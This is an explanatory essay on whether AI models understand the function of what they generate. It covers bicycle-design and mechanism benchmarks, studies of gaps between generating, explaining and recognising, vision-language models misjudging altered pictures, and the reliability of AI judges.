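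The checks on fit also use triangles. A rider's upper leg, lower leg and the distance from the saddle to the pedal form one triangle. Each side must be shorter than the other two together, which gives three constraints. For example, one of BikeBench's test riders has an upper leg of 377 mm and a lower leg of 506 mm, or 883 mm in total. If the pedal at its farthest point is 890 mm from the saddle, this rider can't reach it even with a straight leg. The 7 mm gap would be too small to see in a picture of the bicycle. The same rule for the torso, the arm and the distance to the handlebars gives the other three constraints.

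BikeBench cannot detect the mistakes that Lawson counted, because its 64 values cannot represent them. None of the values determines where the chain runs, and every frame is a conventional diamond, so a model can't loop the chain round both wheels or attach the frame to the front hub. BikeBench fixes most of the relations between the parts and tests whether a model can choose dimensions that work together.

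### How GPT-5 did

Regenwetter and colleagues tested one LLM, OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, on 20 October 2025. The prompt explained every value and score and included 50 example designs with their scores, 25 that met all the constraints and 25 that did not. GPT-5 then had to write a table of 100 new designs for a particular rider, 6,400 numbers in all, without being able to test any of the designs. The researchers repeated this for 100 riders.

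They compared GPT-5 with other methods that could have up to a million designs scored. Some of these methods were generators that used the scores during training to learn to produce designs that scored better. The table gives the average number of constraints each design broke. A method could use scores for the riders it would be tested on under "known riders", but not under "new riders".

| Source of the designs | Known riders | New riders |
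|---|---|---|
| All human-made designs | 2.699 | 2.699 |
| Human-made designs that had passed | 0.000 | 0.112 |
| GPT-5 | 0.448 | 1.288 |
| CTGAN, trained only to imitate, then filtered | 0.000 | 0.318 |
| TVAE, trained only to imitate, then filtered | 0.000 | 0.053 |
| Variational autoencoder trained with the scores | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Diffusion model trained with the scores | 0.000 | 0.042 |
| Adversarial network trained with the scores | 0.000 | 2.579 |
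| Genetic algorithm | 0.000 | Not tested |

GPT-5's designs for known riders broke an average of 0.448 constraints each, about a sixth as many as the human-made designs. At least 55% of GPT-5's designs passed all 40 checks, since every faulty design breaks at least one constraint.

The gap between GPT-5's two results is hard to interpret. Regenwetter and colleagues write that in the setting where GPT-5 did worse, its examples were for the same rider. That contradicts their definition of the settings and may be a mistake.

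The results are now more than a year old and don't show how well current models would do.

### Good scores without knowledge of bicycles

Most of the zeros in the table are there because the methods had access to the checks. CTGAN and TVAE learned only to imitate the human-made designs, most of which fail, but Regenwetter and colleagues then used the scores to discard bad designs. The generators trained with the scores also went through a final filter for known riders. The genetic algorithm passed every check, though it has no representation of what a bicycle is for. It started from valid human designs, changed and combined them at random, and kept the versions that scored best.

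GPT-5 had no such filter, but it could have scored well by copying. Only the six constraints on fit depend on the rider. A model could meet the other 34 by taking a valid example from the prompt and changing only the three of its 64 values that set the paint colour. Valid human designs reused for new riders broke only 0.112 constraints on average, less than a tenth of GPT-5's figure. The prompt encouraged GPT-5 to improve on the examples, so it may have broken constraints while trying to do that.

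The variational autoencoder's result for new riders looks like better evidence of knowledge, because the model could not filter its designs for those riders. It may have learned how saddle height should depend on leg length. But most valid bicycles fit most of the test riders, so it could also have done well by producing designs that suit almost everybody.

A failed check is also ambiguous. GPT-5 had to keep 64 columns in the right order, and swapping two numbers could ruin a design even if the model knew what both meant.

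Regenwetter and colleagues also tested whether generators could learn the constraints from examples. They hid the scores for 26 geometric constraints, each of which more than 95% of the human designs met. For known riders, the diffusion model's average then rose from zero to 1.541 violations per design, and the variational autoencoder's rose to 0.971. Part of the increase probably occurred because the filter could no longer catch these faults. Still, training on about 3,000 designs that nearly always met the hidden constraints was not enough for the generators to meet them reliably. The researchers left GPT-5 out of this experiment to save time and money.

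A design that passes the checks might also fail in reality. Regenwetter and colleagues warn that their geometric checks mainly cover mistakes that generators commonly make and do not guarantee that anyone could build the bicycle. BikeBench estimates strength with a model trained on FRAMED's simulations, rather than simulating each design. When the researchers compared FRAMED's simulations with physical tests of three frames, the simulated frames bent 17% to 32% less than the real ones. They suspect the clamps in the physical tests caused some of this difference.

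Here too, a stronger test would be to ask the model what-if questions, such as what would happen if the walls of the down tube were half as thick. The frame would be lighter, but the stress in it would rise. A model that answered many such questions correctly for unusual frames could not be relying on a filter.

### Newer tests

*BrickBench* (2026) applies similar checks to brick assemblies built by eleven newer AI agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. An assembly is valid only if it uses the required parts, has no colliding bricks and is stable. Vision-language models judge appearance separately, so an assembly that looks good but would fall over can't pass.

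*Can It Actually Work?* (2026) is closer to the bicycle problem. It gives agents loosely worded requests for mechanisms from 46 families and tests in simulation whether the resulting designs perform the requested function. Models that were good at visual 3D modelling were not necessarily good at designing working mechanisms. The agents relied mainly on design programs and simulation and made little use of rendered images, so their successes may be partly due to trial and error, as the genetic algorithm's were.

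Whether a design passes also depends on the assumptions behind the check. In *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* (2026), an LLM chose robot components directly in one condition and helped build a mathematical model of the problem in another. None of the 30 directly chosen designs could be confirmed as feasible under the final models. But an expert's independently built model of the same problem yielded a substantially different set of feasible designs. To a lesser extent, the choice between the two safety-factor thresholds for bicycles also changes which designs pass.

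### What the human designers left out

The human-made bicycles broke an average of 2.7 constraints each, which may seem odd given their source. They came from *BIKED* (Regenwetter, Curry and Ahmed, 2021), a set of about 4,500 designs from the public archive of BikeCAD, a program used mainly by professional frame designers and enthusiasts. A few were jokes or works of art, including one almost three metres long, but most were serious.

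In BikeBench, 95% of the human designs failed the riding test and 80% failed the one-pedal test. These two strength checks account for an average of 1.75 violations per design, about two thirds of the total.

The main cause was tube wall thickness. BikeCAD has no 3D modelling and does not simulate loads, so changing the thickness barely changes what the designer sees. Most designers left the setting alone, and Regenwetter and colleagues found when preparing FRAMED that over 99% of the designs had the same thicknesses.

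The designers did much better on geometry, which they could see. Of the 4,512 designs that went into FRAMED, 222 failed its geometric checks and the software could not build a 3D frame from another 172. Together that is about 9%, compared with the 95% that failed BikeBench's riding test. FRAMED also reports that 3,419 of 4,118 frames failed on strength, but this figure is not evidence about the designers, because the researchers had replaced the original wall thicknesses with random ones between 0.5 and 10 mm to make the data more varied.

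The designers may have known more about strength than these failures suggest. A frame builder might use BikeCAD to settle the shape of a bicycle and choose suitable tubes later. The archive would then contain the shape but not the choice of tubes. A generator that imitated the archive perfectly would produce frames that look right but are too weak, even if the designers could build strong ones.

Most photographs show the chain in the correct position, but nearly every example in BIKED lacks the right wall thickness, so more training on the same designs would not help. The generator needs another source of information, such as the strength scores.

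According to *ASSEMCAD* (2026), the main large collections of engineering designs consist mostly of single parts, so they can't be used to test whether a model understands how parts fit together.

Training data also rarely includes examples of designs that don't work. Regenwetter, Giannone and colleagues (2023), in *Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data*, argue that this is a major reason why generators break constraints. A generator trained only on valid designs has to estimate from those alone where the valid ones stop. On a simple artificial problem, a generator trained on 16,000 valid examples produced invalid ones 11.9% of the time, compared with 2.0% for one trained on 1,000 valid and 1,000 invalid examples.

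The benefit was less consistent on real engineering problems. For bicycle frames, 4.8% of an ordinary generator's designs were invalid. An existing method that used invalid examples reduced this to 2.9%, but the new method's rate was 5.5%, which was not significantly different from the ordinary generator's. For ship hulls, more than 90% of designs were invalid with every method.

### Cabinets without hinges

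Digital 3D models of furniture often lack functional parts as well. An artist who makes a cabinet for a game or a film needs it to look right, so the door may have no hinges and the drawer no rails. Zhao, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Functionalization via Structure Completion and Motion Rectification*, developed a system that adds such parts, a task they call *object functionalization*.

Their system first turns the cabinet into a *functional graph*, a network in which each node is a part and each link is a relation between two parts. A link can mean that two parts touch, that one turns on a hinge or slides along a rail attached to the other, or that a handle is attached to a door or drawer. The graph also records the direction in which each movable part moves. In an ordinary 3D model, the door and the side panel may only touch, so the system has to infer that a hinge should link them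 and which edge of the door it belongs on. A second program then fits a ready-made hinge to the two parts.

To train the system, Zhao and colleagues assembled FurFun-233, a set of 233 pieces of furniture, each in a non-functional and a functional version. People labelled the parts and inserted the hinges, rails and handles by hand. The researchers also damaged the functional graphs in many ways, for example by removing all the handles, and trained the system to restore them. On a separate collection, the system predicted 56% of the motions correctly without the damaged graphs and 84% with five times as much training data made this way.

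In that collection, PartNet-Mobility, people had already recorded how each furniture door and drawer moves. Zhao and colleagues report that over 80% of these annotations for storage furniture contained errors in the axis or range of motion. Some errors make a door swing through the side of its cabinet. The annotators surely knew how to open a cupboard, but the models had no physical hinges, so an annotator could place an axis where the door wouldn't work.

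The researchers tested 345 models from the collection. They moved each part through its full range in 50 steps, measuring how often it cut into the rest of the furniture and whether it stayed connected. The table shows results for Particulate and SINGAPO, earlier systems that predict motion without adding hardware, before and after Zhao and colleagues added hinges and rails.

| Source of the motion | Plausible motions | Steps with a collision, before / after | Parts that stayed connected, before / after |
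|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotations | Not rated | 19.2% / 5.2% | 49.1% / 97.2% |
| Particulate | 96.5% | 7.9% / 5.5% | 13.2% / 96.5% |
| SINGAPO | 93% | 28.7% / 27.0% | 48.4% / 73.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues' system | 96.3% | 4.4% after | 98.1% after |

Particulate moved 96.5% of the parts believably, but only 13.2% of them stayed connected to the furniture, so plausible movement does not guarantee a working mechanism. A door might look fine in an animation while floating beside the cabinet. The rise in connected parts after the repair is partly automatic, since hinges are designed to join parts. The drop in collisions is better evidence that the hardware also corrected the motion.

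The system may rely heavily on part names for some collections of models. On 50 models from another collection, it predicted 85.8% of motions correctly with labels such as "door" and "drawer", but only 52.9% with all labels hidden. Someone who understood hinges could usually recognise a door from its shape and position. On PartNet-Mobility, hiding the labels reduced the system's accuracy only from 87.0% to 82.1%.

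Whether a missing part is a fault also sometimes depends on how people use the furniture. The system added a top to every cabinet that lacked one, but a kitchen cabinet may have no top because it goes under a shared worktop. Neither a rule nor a graph can determine whether the missing top is a fault without information about where the cabinet will stand.

Zhao and colleagues also tried general-purpose models on a few examples. They connected Claude 4.5 Sonnet to the 3D program Blender and asked it only to "functionalize the object", but it made no meaningful changes. When they named the kinds of parts to add, it put some in the wrong place and left others floating. It added shelves satisfactorily after they gave it detailed instructions. They gave Google's Gemini 20 complete functional graphs as examples, but many parts in the graph it returned weren't linked to anything. Claude's success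 with the shelves suggests that at least some of its trouble came from determining which parts the cabinet needed, not only from operating Blender.

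## Tests that compare making with explaining and recognising

When a model draws a bicycle with its frame attached to the front hub, the drawing alone does not show whether the model lacks the relevant knowledge or failed to use it. A *paired test* can distinguish these explanations by giving the model a second task that depends on the same knowledge, such as asking whether a rider could steer that bicycle, and comparing the two results.

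| Draws a frame that can steer | Says that the faulty frame cannot steer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model has the knowledge and uses it in both tasks |
| No | Yes | The model has the knowledge but did not use it in the drawing |
| Yes | No | The model reproduced a familiar shape |
| No | No | The model lacks the knowledge, or both tasks were too hard for other reasons |

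Lawson's bicycle study, in which people both drew the missing parts and chose among pictures, was a test of this kind.

Guessing can hide a gap or create a false one. A model can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question, but it will hardly ever draw a working bicycle by accident. Suppose it knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest:

score = k + (1 − k)/2

If a model draws 40% of its bicycles correctly and gets 70% of the yes-or-no questions right, there is no gap between drawing and recognising once guessing is taken into account. A model that knows the answer to 40% of the questions and guesses on the other 60% will get about half of those guesses right, which brings its score to 70%.

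One task may also be harder than the other for everyone. Most people can spot a badly drawn hand but can't draw a good one. Researchers have to know how much people's scores on the two tasks differ before they can learn anything from the difference in a model's scores.

### The generative AI paradox

West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that models differ from people in this respect. People usually need some understanding before they can produce expert work, while models may learn to produce such work without it. The hypothesis for a task *t* is

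g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⇒ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

Here *g* measures how well a person or model generates answers, *u* measures how well they understand them, and ε is a margin large enough to matter. If a person and a model write equally good summaries, for example, then under the hypothesis the person should be clearly better at telling good summaries from bad ones. This can hold even if the model scores no higher at writing than at judging.

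For text, West and colleagues took tasks from 13 existing datasets, such as continuing a conversation or answering a commonsense question. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote answers in one version of each task and had to choose the right answer from a list in the other. Crowd workers graded the written answers and did the multiple-choice version themselves. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model beat people at writing answers but lost to them at choosing, and on seven of those, both models did.

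In a summarising task, GPT-4 always chose the right answer when the wrong ones were far off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People did well in both cases.

The models also answered questions about their own writing. In one task, a model wrote an article to fit a given summary and then had to pick the best summary of that article. Both models made frequent errors, and people who read the same text did better. GPT-4 also wrote a story about three friends who spend years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design.

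The experiment doesn't show that the same people were good at both writing answers and choosing them, because the human-written answers came from the datasets, while crowd workers did the multiple-choice tasks. West and colleagues also assumed, without testing, that people could answer questions about their own writing almost perfectly.

The evidence from pictures is weaker still, because Midjourney generated the pictures and other models tried to pick out the correct one or answer questions about it. One of these models, OpenCLIP, chose correctly every time among easy alternatives but only about 69% of the time among hard ones. Its errors show a limit of OpenCLIP and are not evidence about Midjourney's understanding.

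Midjourney's pictures were correct less often than the judging models' choices. The paradox holds for pictures only because West and colleagues assumed that an average person could not match Midjourney's style. That assumption is reasonable for style but doubtful for function, because 56% of Lawson's first group drew the missing parts of a bicycle without a disabling error, and they needed no artistic skill.

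West and colleagues suggest that training may cause the gap, because it rewards a model for reproducing its data and encourages understanding only where understanding helps with that. Models are also trained on far more text than any person reads (all of Wikipedia would take an average reader over 32 years), so they can often reuse a solution that a person would have to work out.

### Potemkin understanding

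A model may also explain a concept correctly and then fail to use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names this failure after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

The argument starts from why exams work for people. An exam can test understanding with questions on only a tiny part of a subject because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake. A model might misunderstand haikus in ways that no person does, and the same questions might miss those misunderstandings.

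To make this precise, let *X* contain every statement and example that bears on a concept. An *interpretation* f gives each item in *X* a 1 if it counts the item as valid and a 0 if it does not. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F is the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A *keystone* is a smallest possible set of items S for which

if f is in F, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

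A person who gets the keystone right must have the concept right. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets the keystone right but differs from f\* on some other item.

Suppose that people hold only three ideas about where a bicycle's chain goes:

| Who judges | "The chain joins the pedals to the rear wheel" | Drawing with the chain round both wheels | Drawing with the chain from the pedals to the front wheel |
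|---|---|---|---|
| Person with the correct idea | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person who thinks the chain joins the wheels | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person who thinks the pedals drive the front wheel | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A model | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The statement in quotation marks is a keystone for people because only the person with the correct idea accepts it. The model accepts it too, but also accepts a drawing with the chain round both wheels. No person in the table accepts both. An exam made of keystones is a fair test of a model only if all the model's possible misunderstandings of the concept are ones that people also have.

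Mancoridis and colleagues give an example from GPT-4o. The model correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to fill in the third line of a poem whose other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost", it ended the line with "soft". It then correctly answered that "out" and "soft" do not rhyme. GPT-4o could therefore explain the scheme and judge the rhyme, but it did not apply these abilities when writing the line.

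### How often models failed to use a concept

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models defined the concept correctly in 211 of 224 cases (94.2%). For each concept it had defined correctly, a model then had to decide whether an example fitted the concept, write a new example under set conditions, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit. The table gives the percentage of failures.

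| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 29 | 43 | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 38 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29 | 38 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24 | 39 | 52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| All seven | 28 | 40 | 40 |

The published failure rates for classification are twice as high, 55% overall, because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled them so that pure guessing would count as complete failure, the same correction as in the formula above. The correction changes which task looks harder. The models gave fewer wrong answers when classifying than when generating, but if they guessed whenever they couldn't classify an example, they could classify only about 45% without guessing, while 60% of their generated examples were right.

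These models therefore explained concepts much better than they used them, and probably made examples somewhat better than they recognised them. West and colleagues predicted the direction of the second gap. The two findings are compatible because reciting a definition and judging an example are different skills. Models can repeat a definition almost word for word from their training data, which they can't do with a new example.

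Some failures may have had little to do with the concept. A single generation prompt could require a literary technique, a theme such as friendship, some dialogue and the word "gravity". For the psychological biases, a model had to illustrate two biases while avoiding a third. Each model also generated only one example per concept, so chance alone could move its generation rate by about 18 points either way.

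In *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, a correct definition doesn't prove understanding even in people. The contributor also criticises Mancoridis and colleagues for using 40 Reddit posts as test material for the psychological biases and for not including a human comparison group. They argue from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they did not measure how often people do.

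The post also accuses Mancoridis and colleagues of inflating their figures by doubling them. Only the classification figures had been doubled, but the post halves the results for all three tasks, so it gives the failure rate for generating and editing as 20% instead of 40%. Even with these lower figures, the post's author thought people would probably do better and took the results as some evidence that models generalise poorly.

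Mancoridis and colleagues enlarged the keystone to address the worry about memorised definitions. A model now had to define a concept and classify several examples correctly, and it counted as understanding the concept if it then classified ten more correctly. The larger keystone helped only modestly. However, the standard is strict, since a model that classifies 95% of examples correctly would get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

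They also tested whether models are consistent. A model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether it fitted the concept. The two answers conflicted in 32% of cases for GPT-4o and about 31% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but in only about 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which reason before answering.

Reasoning did not remove every inconsistency. In another test, a model answered a question correctly, wrote and answered related questions, and then graded its answers. It also had to write slightly wrong answers and grade those. The grades from o3-mini, a reasoning model, differed from the expected ones 33% of the time, slightly above the 31% average for all nine models tested. A disagreement may come from a small slip in an answer or from a misunderstood concept. All nine models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates do not describe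 current models.

### Counting legs from memory

A model's knowledge of the usual object can interfere with its judgement of a picture. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed five vision-language models ordinary pictures of familiar things, such as animals and brand logos. The models named each thing and counted its parts without error. The researchers then changed the pictures, for example by adding a fifth leg to a dog or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

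| Altered picture | Average accuracy of the five models |
|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.1% |
| Game boards with a row or column added or removed | 2.3% |
| Logos of car and shoe brands | 6.1% |
| Flags with a star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% |
| Chessboards with a piece removed or replaced | 26.3% |

The animal test used 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. The models tested included Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, among the strongest models of early 2025. When the models were wrong, they gave the usual number of legs 94% of the time. GPT-5, released later that year, counted the chess pieces correctly 85% of the time but the animals' legs only 5%.

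The pictures were clear enough to count from, since people could count the legs almost perfectly after looking for two seconds. Moondream-2B, a tiny model trained to point at and count objects, got 74% right. Molmo-72B got 90% right when it pointed to the legs before answering.

When Vo and colleagues told the models not to rely on prior knowledge, average accuracy across all their tests rose by only 1.9 points, and asking the models to double-check added 2.7. Removing the background helped much more, raising accuracy from 17% to 38%, perhaps because it left fewer visual cues to the familiar answer.

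To find out where the information was lost, Vo and colleagues examined the internal processing of a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision-S. Its vision encoder turns a picture into numbers, which a language model then uses to write the answer. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals using only the model's internal numbers. The classifier was right 95% of the time on the encoder's output and 89% of the time on the last layer of the language model, but the model itself answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals.

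The model therefore seems to have had the information but not used it. However, an image editor had added the fifth leg to each five-legged animal, so the classifier could have learned to detect traces of the editing as well as the leg itself. Accuracy was also high in a version of the test with plain rectangles, which had no such traces, but this doesn't rule out the possibility that the traces helped the classifier with the animals.

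In this study, the models could state how many legs a dog has but failed to detect an extra leg in an image. Similarly, a model that can describe where a bicycle chain usually runs may report a correct chain in a drawing that lacks one, much as models did with the altered photographs in *MissingBench-Verified*.

### Noticing badly connected parts

Some generated pictures show the wrong number of parts, such as an extra leg, but in pictures of bicycles the more common fault is that the parts connect wrongly. In *SALART-VQA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether 20 vision-language models notice these and other faults in generated pictures. They collected 475 pictures with one obvious defect each and 356 similar photographs of real scenes. For each picture, a model had to say whether there was an obvious defect, name the affected region, choose the box around it and pick the right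 description. The last three questions included "none of these" as an option.

The category that Zhang and colleagues call *topology* covers parts that merge, separate, pass through each other or attach in the wrong place. The last column of the table below gives results for that category alone.

| Judge | Defective pictures flagged | Real photographs flagged | All four answers right, any defect | All four answers right, badly connected parts |
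|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 0.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 49.7% | 53.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4% | 6.7% | 32.6% | 45.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.3% | 31.7% | 33.3% | 34.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 0% | 11.8% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 0% | 1.9% | 2.4% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which drew a correct bicycle in February 2026, flagged nearly every defective picture but also half of the real photographs. It fully identified the defect in only 53% of the defective pictures, so it often flagged them for the wrong reason. GPT-5.4 never flagged a real photograph, but it missed 95% of the defects.

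All five models in the table did slightly or clearly better on badly connected parts than on defects overall. But Zhang and colleagues chose only defects that stand out to a human viewer, and a chain that runs neatly to the wrong wheel would not. The models would therefore probably do no better on mechanical defects than they did on these obvious ones.

A model that fails to flag a defect may still have detected it. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B flagged only 21% of the defective pictures, but it chose the right description of the defect from five options for 52%. For most of the pictures where it chose correctly, it had answered in a separate conversation that there was no obvious defect. Guessing would account for some of these correct answers, but not most. The model may tend not to call a picture defective until the options suggest what to look for.

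Zhang and colleagues tested the commercial models in April 2026, and companies have released stronger ones since.

### Using a model as the judge

Many studies of generated pictures rely on an AI judge, and its errors can change the result completely. If a share *p* of the pictures is faulty, the share that the judge flags is

flagged = p × (share of faulty pictures it catches) + (1 − p) × (share of sound pictures it flags)

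If the judges made errors at the rates in the table, then out of 100 bicycle drawings, 20 of them faulty, Gemini 3.1 Pro would flag about 60, Claude Opus 4.6 about 10 and GPT-5.4 only one. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite would flag 22, which is close to the actual 20, but about five of those would be sound, and it would miss three of the faulty drawings.

Researchers can correct the total if they know how often the judge makes each kind of error. They have to measure these error rates on drawings like those in the study, because a judge may do better or worse on line drawings than on photographs. Castillo did not measure them for the AI judge in the pelican experiment.

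Asking the judge several times does not replace such a check. Vo and colleagues asked o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 each question five times. On average, 93% of a model's answers to a question matched its most common answer, but only 18% of the answers were correct, so a majority vote would have kept most of the errors.

A comparison between two generators is more reliable than an absolute count, but only if the judge is equally accurate for both, which may not be the case. If a judge fills in missing parts from memory, it will probably do so more often when the rest of the picture looks convincing. A generator that draws realistic bicycles without chains could then score higher than one that draws crude but workable ones.

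Narrow questions should help. A researcher could show the judge only the front half of the bicycle and ask which tubes reach the front hub, instead of asking whether the bicycle is correct. Two findings support this approach: Vo and colleagues saw a gain from removing backgrounds, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gave correct descriptions. Neither study tested the approach on machines.

Researchers should also check that the judge has received the picture. When Zhang and colleagues left out the picture and offered "no image was provided" as an answer, GPT-5.4 chose that answer every time, but Claude Opus 4.6 chose it only 32% of the time and otherwise gave a verdict on the missing picture.

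People who check the judge's work need to know how the object functions, so a bicycle mechanic would be better at checking chains and frames than a crowd worker. For SVG drawings, a program can also read the coordinates and check whether any frame tube ends at the front hub, if the code or a person identifies which lines are the frame.

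## Mechanical and tool-use problems

A mechanical problem requires a model to predict how objects will behave, such as which of two wheels will turn faster. Recognising the objects isn't enough, but a model can still reach the right answer with a rule of thumb that happens to work for that problem.

### Which gear turns faster?

A middle gear drives two identical small gears, one on each side. The small gear on the right is B. The one on the left is fixed to a larger gear, A, so those two turn together. Which turns faster, A or B?

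Suppose the middle gear has 40 teeth and each small gear has 20.

1. One turn of the middle gear moves 40 teeth past each small gear.
2. Each small gear therefore turns 40 ÷ 20 = 2 times.
3. A is fixed to the small gear on the left, so it also turns twice.

A and B turn at the same rate, but A's rim moves faster because it is farther from the axle.

*Evaluation of Small Vision-Language Models on Qualitative Mechanical Problems* (Ansah, Banerjee and Ghimire, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL on this problem. Both models answered that B turns faster. Gemma reasoned as if A drove B directly, and Qwen claimed that B had fewer teeth than the identical gear on the left.

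Both answers fit the shortcut that smaller gears turn faster. This shortcut works when two gears mesh directly. If A had 40 teeth and drove a 20-tooth B, B would turn twice as fast. So a model could do well on a test full of such pairs without working out which gear drives which.

In another problem, Qwen gave the right answer for the wrong reason. Three water wheels stand in a river that turns them clockwise, and a pipe above each wheel pours water onto it. The water lands left of the axle on wheel A, directly above it on B, and right of it on C. Water landing on the right pushes that side down, which adds to the clockwise rotation, so C turns fastest.

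Qwen answered C, but its explanation was that C's pipe was at the bottom of the blade, which gave the water more time to speed up. If the river ran the other way, the wheels would turn anticlockwise and A would be fastest, but Qwen's explanation gives no reason to change the answer in that case.

### Scores on the Bennett-type problems

Both problems resemble those in the Bennett Mechanical Comprehension Test, which employers use to assess job applicants. Ansah and colleagues took 30 problems from a commercial practice set, covering hydraulics, gears and belts, sound, forces, and heat. They checked each model's written reasoning as well as its answer.

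| Result | Gemma 3 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound reasoning | 9 | 12 |
| Right answer, faulty reasoning | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong answer, faulty reasoning | 12 | 10 |
| Wrong answer, missed something in the picture | 7 | 6 |

Gemma got 11 right and Qwen 14. Bennett problems have three to five options, so guessing would get between six and ten right. The researchers did not test people on the same problems, and they tested no frontier models. The versions of Gemma and Qwen they used have 4 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which was small even for 2025. The scores are weak evidence of what current models can do, but the errors are useful examples.

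A wrong answer can come from misreading the picture, not knowing the relevant rule, or knowing the rule and failing to apply it. It is hard to tell which from a single answer. In one problem, a blast occurs at the same distance from a submarine, either in air or in water. The sound arrives sooner through water, where it travels at about 1,480 metres per second, compared with 340 in air.

Qwen stated the rule that sound travels faster in water, but it placed the submarine closer to the blast in the air and gave more weight to distance. Ansah and colleagues classed this as a failure to read the picture. Qwen also failed to apply the rule, because the submarine would have to be more than four times closer for the sound through air to reach it first.

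Stronger models also give right answers with wrong explanations. In *World Models in Words*, Bourigault (2026) had seven models describe the starting situation, the change and the result before answering physics questions. A program then checked whether the description was physically possible and matched the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, answering 76% of the questions correctly, but 18% of its correct answers came with a description that failed the check. For the other models, including GPT-5.5, the share was as high as 42%.

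Some of these failures may be minor, since a wrong unit or sign was enough to fail. The program also made mistakes, although it agreed fairly well with human reviewers on most kinds of error. A model's description may not reflect how it reached its answer. Still, scoring only the answers would have counted all these cases as successes.

### When the amount stays the same

Children usually understand by late childhood that pouring water into a narrower glass raises its level but doesn't change the amount. Psychologists call this understanding *conservation*. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, tested 112 models for it with frames from short videos of someone spreading out a row of coins, moving a straw, pouring a liquid or reshaping a lump of playdough.

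A model that always answered "the same" would get every ordinary conservation problem right. Luo and colleagues therefore paired each of the 192 videos with one in which the amount does change. For example, the person adds a coin while spreading out the row, or leaves some of the water in the first glass. Each question had three options: "the same", "more" or "less".

| Who answered | Amount stays the same | Amount changes | Both videos in a pair right |
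|---|---|---|---|
| Six people, on a sample of the questions | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 44% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 45% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 36% | 33% |
| InternVL3.5 1B, a very small model | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| Always answering "the same" | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Guessing | 33% | 33% | 11% |

The very small model beat Gemini on the ordinary problems but almost never detected a change, so its high score on those problems is not evidence that it understands conservation.

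Gemini, Claude and GPT-5 did better than this. A model that guessed on both videos would get the pair right only one time in nine, so all three models used some information from the pictures. Luo and colleagues compare the pair scores with a chance level of 33%, which is too high and makes it look as if GPT-5 was guessing. The three models were among the strongest of 2025, and companies have released several generations since, so the "cannot" in the paper's title is stronger than its evidence supports.

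To find the source of the preference for "the same", the researchers replaced the frames with blank white images. The 62 models in this test still answered "the same" about 70% to 85% of the time. The wording of the question alone seems to prompt this answer, perhaps because the models' training data included descriptions of the classic experiments with children.

Written descriptions of the videos did not solve the problem either. Twelve models given them still mostly answered "the same" for coins and straws. For water and playdough, they switched to answering that the amount had changed, which made them wrong on nearly all the videos in which it had not. If the models had only been misreading the pictures, accurate descriptions should have helped with both kinds of video.

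Luo and colleagues also explained conservation before each question, and the models still missed nearly all the changes. This is weak evidence that they could not apply the rule, because the explanation was that quantities stay the same when their appearance changes, which suggested the wrong answer in half of the videos.

### Knowing the rule for a lever

A weight far from a lever's pivot has more effect than the same weight close to it. One finds each side's turning effect, or torque, by multiplying weight by distance, and the side with the larger torque goes down. Mak, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicsMind*, include a picture of a lever with 20 kilograms on the left and 5 on the right. Three models applied this rule to the same picture:

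| Model | Left side | Right side | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 kg × 1 = 20 | 5 kg × 8 = 40 | The right side sinks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 kg × 2 = 40 | 5 kg × 4 = 20 | The left side sinks |
| Grok 4 | 20 kg × the same distance | 5 kg × the same distance | The left side sinks |

All three applied the rule and did the arithmetic correctly, but they read different distances from the picture, so at least two must have misread it.

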